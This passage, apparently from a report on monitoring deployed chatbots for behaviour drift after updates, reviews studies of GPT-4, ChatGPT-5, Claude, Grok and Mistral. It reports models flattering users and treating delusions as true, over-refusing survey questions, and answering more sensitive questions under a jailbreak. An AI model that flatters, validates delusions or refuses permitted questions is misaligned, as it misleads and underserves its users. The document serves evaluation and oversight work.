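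Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two Princeton computer scientists, disagreed, pointing out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers. They added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" while the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Testing only primes made that change in guessing look like a collapse in ability.

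Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 composites, which produced the figures above. The March version still did much better, so the original choice of numbers can't be the whole explanation. But Narayanan and Kapoor removed every composite with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues picked composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have such a factor. The March version may have recognised easy composites, such as even numbers, and guessed "prime" for the hard ones, which would fit both results.

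The programming result has a simpler explanation. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of its programs passed, compared with 52% for the March version. The June version was therefore better at programming but worse at following the instruction to write only code. The change would still have broken a product that ran the output automatically.

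The safety results were mixed too. On 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, GPT-4 answered 21% in March and 5% in June. With a well-known jailbreak added, the rate fell from 78% to 31%. But its refusals became shorter and explained less, and the share of opinion-survey questions it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. Separate limits on dangerous answers and unnecessary refusals would have passed the drop in answers to sensitive questions and flagged the drop in survey answers for a closer look.

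The survey part of the study included a null test, which ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice. The two runs gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, whereas answers differed between the March and June versions on 27%. Random variation therefore can't explain most of that difference.

### ChatGPT-5 tested two months apart

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied whether chatbots encourage delusions. Another AI model played a trusting user in 20-turn conversations that began with prompts about conspiracies, mania and similar subjects. Graders counted harmful behaviours, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, and protective ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

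SpiralBench tested the API name gpt-5-chat-latest in mid-August 2025 and found that ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. A later study tested the same name in early October and, comparing its results with SpiralBench's, found that the ratio had roughly reversed. The name is an alias for whichever version ChatGPT is using, so OpenAI may simply have pointed it at a new snapshot.

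GPT-4o, which went through the same tests, scored about the same on both dates. This makes it less likely that a change in the simulated user or the grading caused the reversal. The size of the change is less certain, because the comparison used only 14 conversations on each date and relied on an AI grader. For October, human graders also scored protective behaviour at about 2.6 times harmful behaviour, a much smaller gap than in the AI grades.

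The reversal was an improvement, so it should have triggered a test for any change but not a one-sided test for harm. Still, safety test results from August no longer described the model accurately by October.

Kirgis and colleagues also found large differences between the API and the chat page. GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour was 12.7 per turn through the API and 7.4 on the chat page, although OpenAI presents the two as equivalent. ChatGPT-5's scores were closer, at 1.95 through the API and 2.26 on the chat page. An API test can therefore overstate or understate the harm to people who use the chat page.

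### Daily tests and a year-old snapshot

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, tested chat pages every day for a month, from 13 September to 12 October 2026. Five chatbot configurations scored the effects of 40 presidential actions and 15 possible reforms, twice a day in fresh chats. The second run each day served as a null test. Vasilyev found three changes that left little or no trace on the page:

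- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data. On the same days its comments were 16% longer and it rated the reforms as having smaller effects.
- On 27 September, Mistral moved the account to a new version of its chat product. The visible sign was a renamed option, but comments became three to four times longer and the chatbot became much less confident.
- On five days before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5 gave far more neutral scores. At its highest effort setting, the share of zero scores rose from 2.5% to 14.3%. Nobody outside Anthropic knows why.

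The Mistral result is the clearest because it coincided with a documented move and lasted for the rest of the month. Vasilyev found the unusual Opus days by looking through the data, which makes a chance pattern more likely, but a comparison based on the release date was also significant for 11 of 12 measures. The same-day null test understates day-to-day noise because both runs used the same question order, and that order changed between days. None of the measures covered a safety behaviour, but daily tests of honesty or refusals could use the same method.

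Even a dated snapshot may not behave the same way a year later. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini asked one GPT-4.1 snapshot to decide how much to invest in a startup, changing only the founder's name and university. The same prompts were used in September 2025 and September 2026, and each run collected 5,400 answers. The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for French names disappeared. A repeat five weeks later put the elite-university advantage at 0.38, so short-term variation was small.

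The overall pattern of bias differed significantly between the two years, but no individual effect differed significantly under the strictest test. Facchini couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed the serving software or replaced the model, and the 2025 data didn't show which model had answered. Most of the biases shrank, so many people would welcome the drift if it was real.

### User complaints

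Complaints were the first useful signal in several of these cases, and they can cover situations that no test includes. Willison (2026) wrote in April that the many complaints about Claude Code had been "grounded in real problems". Willison (2023) had been sceptical of similar complaints about GPT-4, and thought people were more likely noticing its flaws as the novelty wore off. Both explanations are reasonable, and complaints alone are not enough to tell which is right. Complaints may also rise because a model has more users, people give it harder tasks, or a popular post encourages others to complain.

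Narayanan and Kapoor suggested another possibility, that an update can make prompts written to suit the earlier version fail even if the model is just as capable. The behaviour has then changed and the complaint is justified, but a different prompt may be enough to fix the problem.

Complaints can also follow an improvement. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained that it was cold and had forgotten their rapport, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Yet in SpiralBench's first results, GPT-5 was much less flattering than GPT-4o and less likely to escalate a delusion. Some users may have missed the behaviour that made the older model harmful.

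A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence. If the deployer's assistant starts giving better help with fraud, the people it helps have no reason to complain, and their victims may never learn that an AI was involved. The deployer therefore needs its test battery for such behaviours even when its users seem satisfied.

The most useful complaints include something another person can test. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, with shallower reasoning. InfoQ reported that Anthropic's account did not confirm every claim, but that the symptoms matched closely. Records of ordinary work can't rule out a change in the tasks themselves, which would require running the same saved tasks with the old and new settings. Anthropic said that users who sent in reports or posted specific, reproducible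 examples made the fixes possible.

### Layers and signals

The table compares the companies' cases by what changed and what revealed the problem.

| Update | What changed | What revealed the problem | Time from change to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | Early use and user feedback | About 5 days |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Replies visible on X | xAI explained it after 2 days |
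| Grok, July 2025 | Code that supplied instructions | Replies visible on X | Paused after 16 hours |
| Claude's first serving bug, 2025 | Routing | User complaints | 30 days |
| Claude Code, 4 March 2026 | Default reasoning effort | User complaints | 34 days |
| Claude Code, 26 March 2026 | Handling of old reasoning | User complaints | 15 days |
| Claude Code, 16 April 2026 | System prompt | Broader tests, run after complaints | 4 days |

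Only the GPT-4o update changed the weights. Someone who checked for new model versions would have missed the other six, and someone who tested only the API might have missed them too. Anthropic states that the Claude Code changes did not affect its API, and the May change to Grok was in the prompt of its reply bot on X. A deployer should run at least some tests through the same product its customers use, with the same settings and long enough conversations.

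The quickest fixes followed failures that were obvious or that somebody had a specific test for. Grok's replies were public and shocking, while the routing fault gave a minority of users worse answers in private. These seven cases can't show how well release checks work in general, because companies rarely publish the updates their checks stopped. But in all of them, the fault reached users before it was caught, and in most, a test aimed at the affected behaviour, server or type of session could probably have found it sooner.
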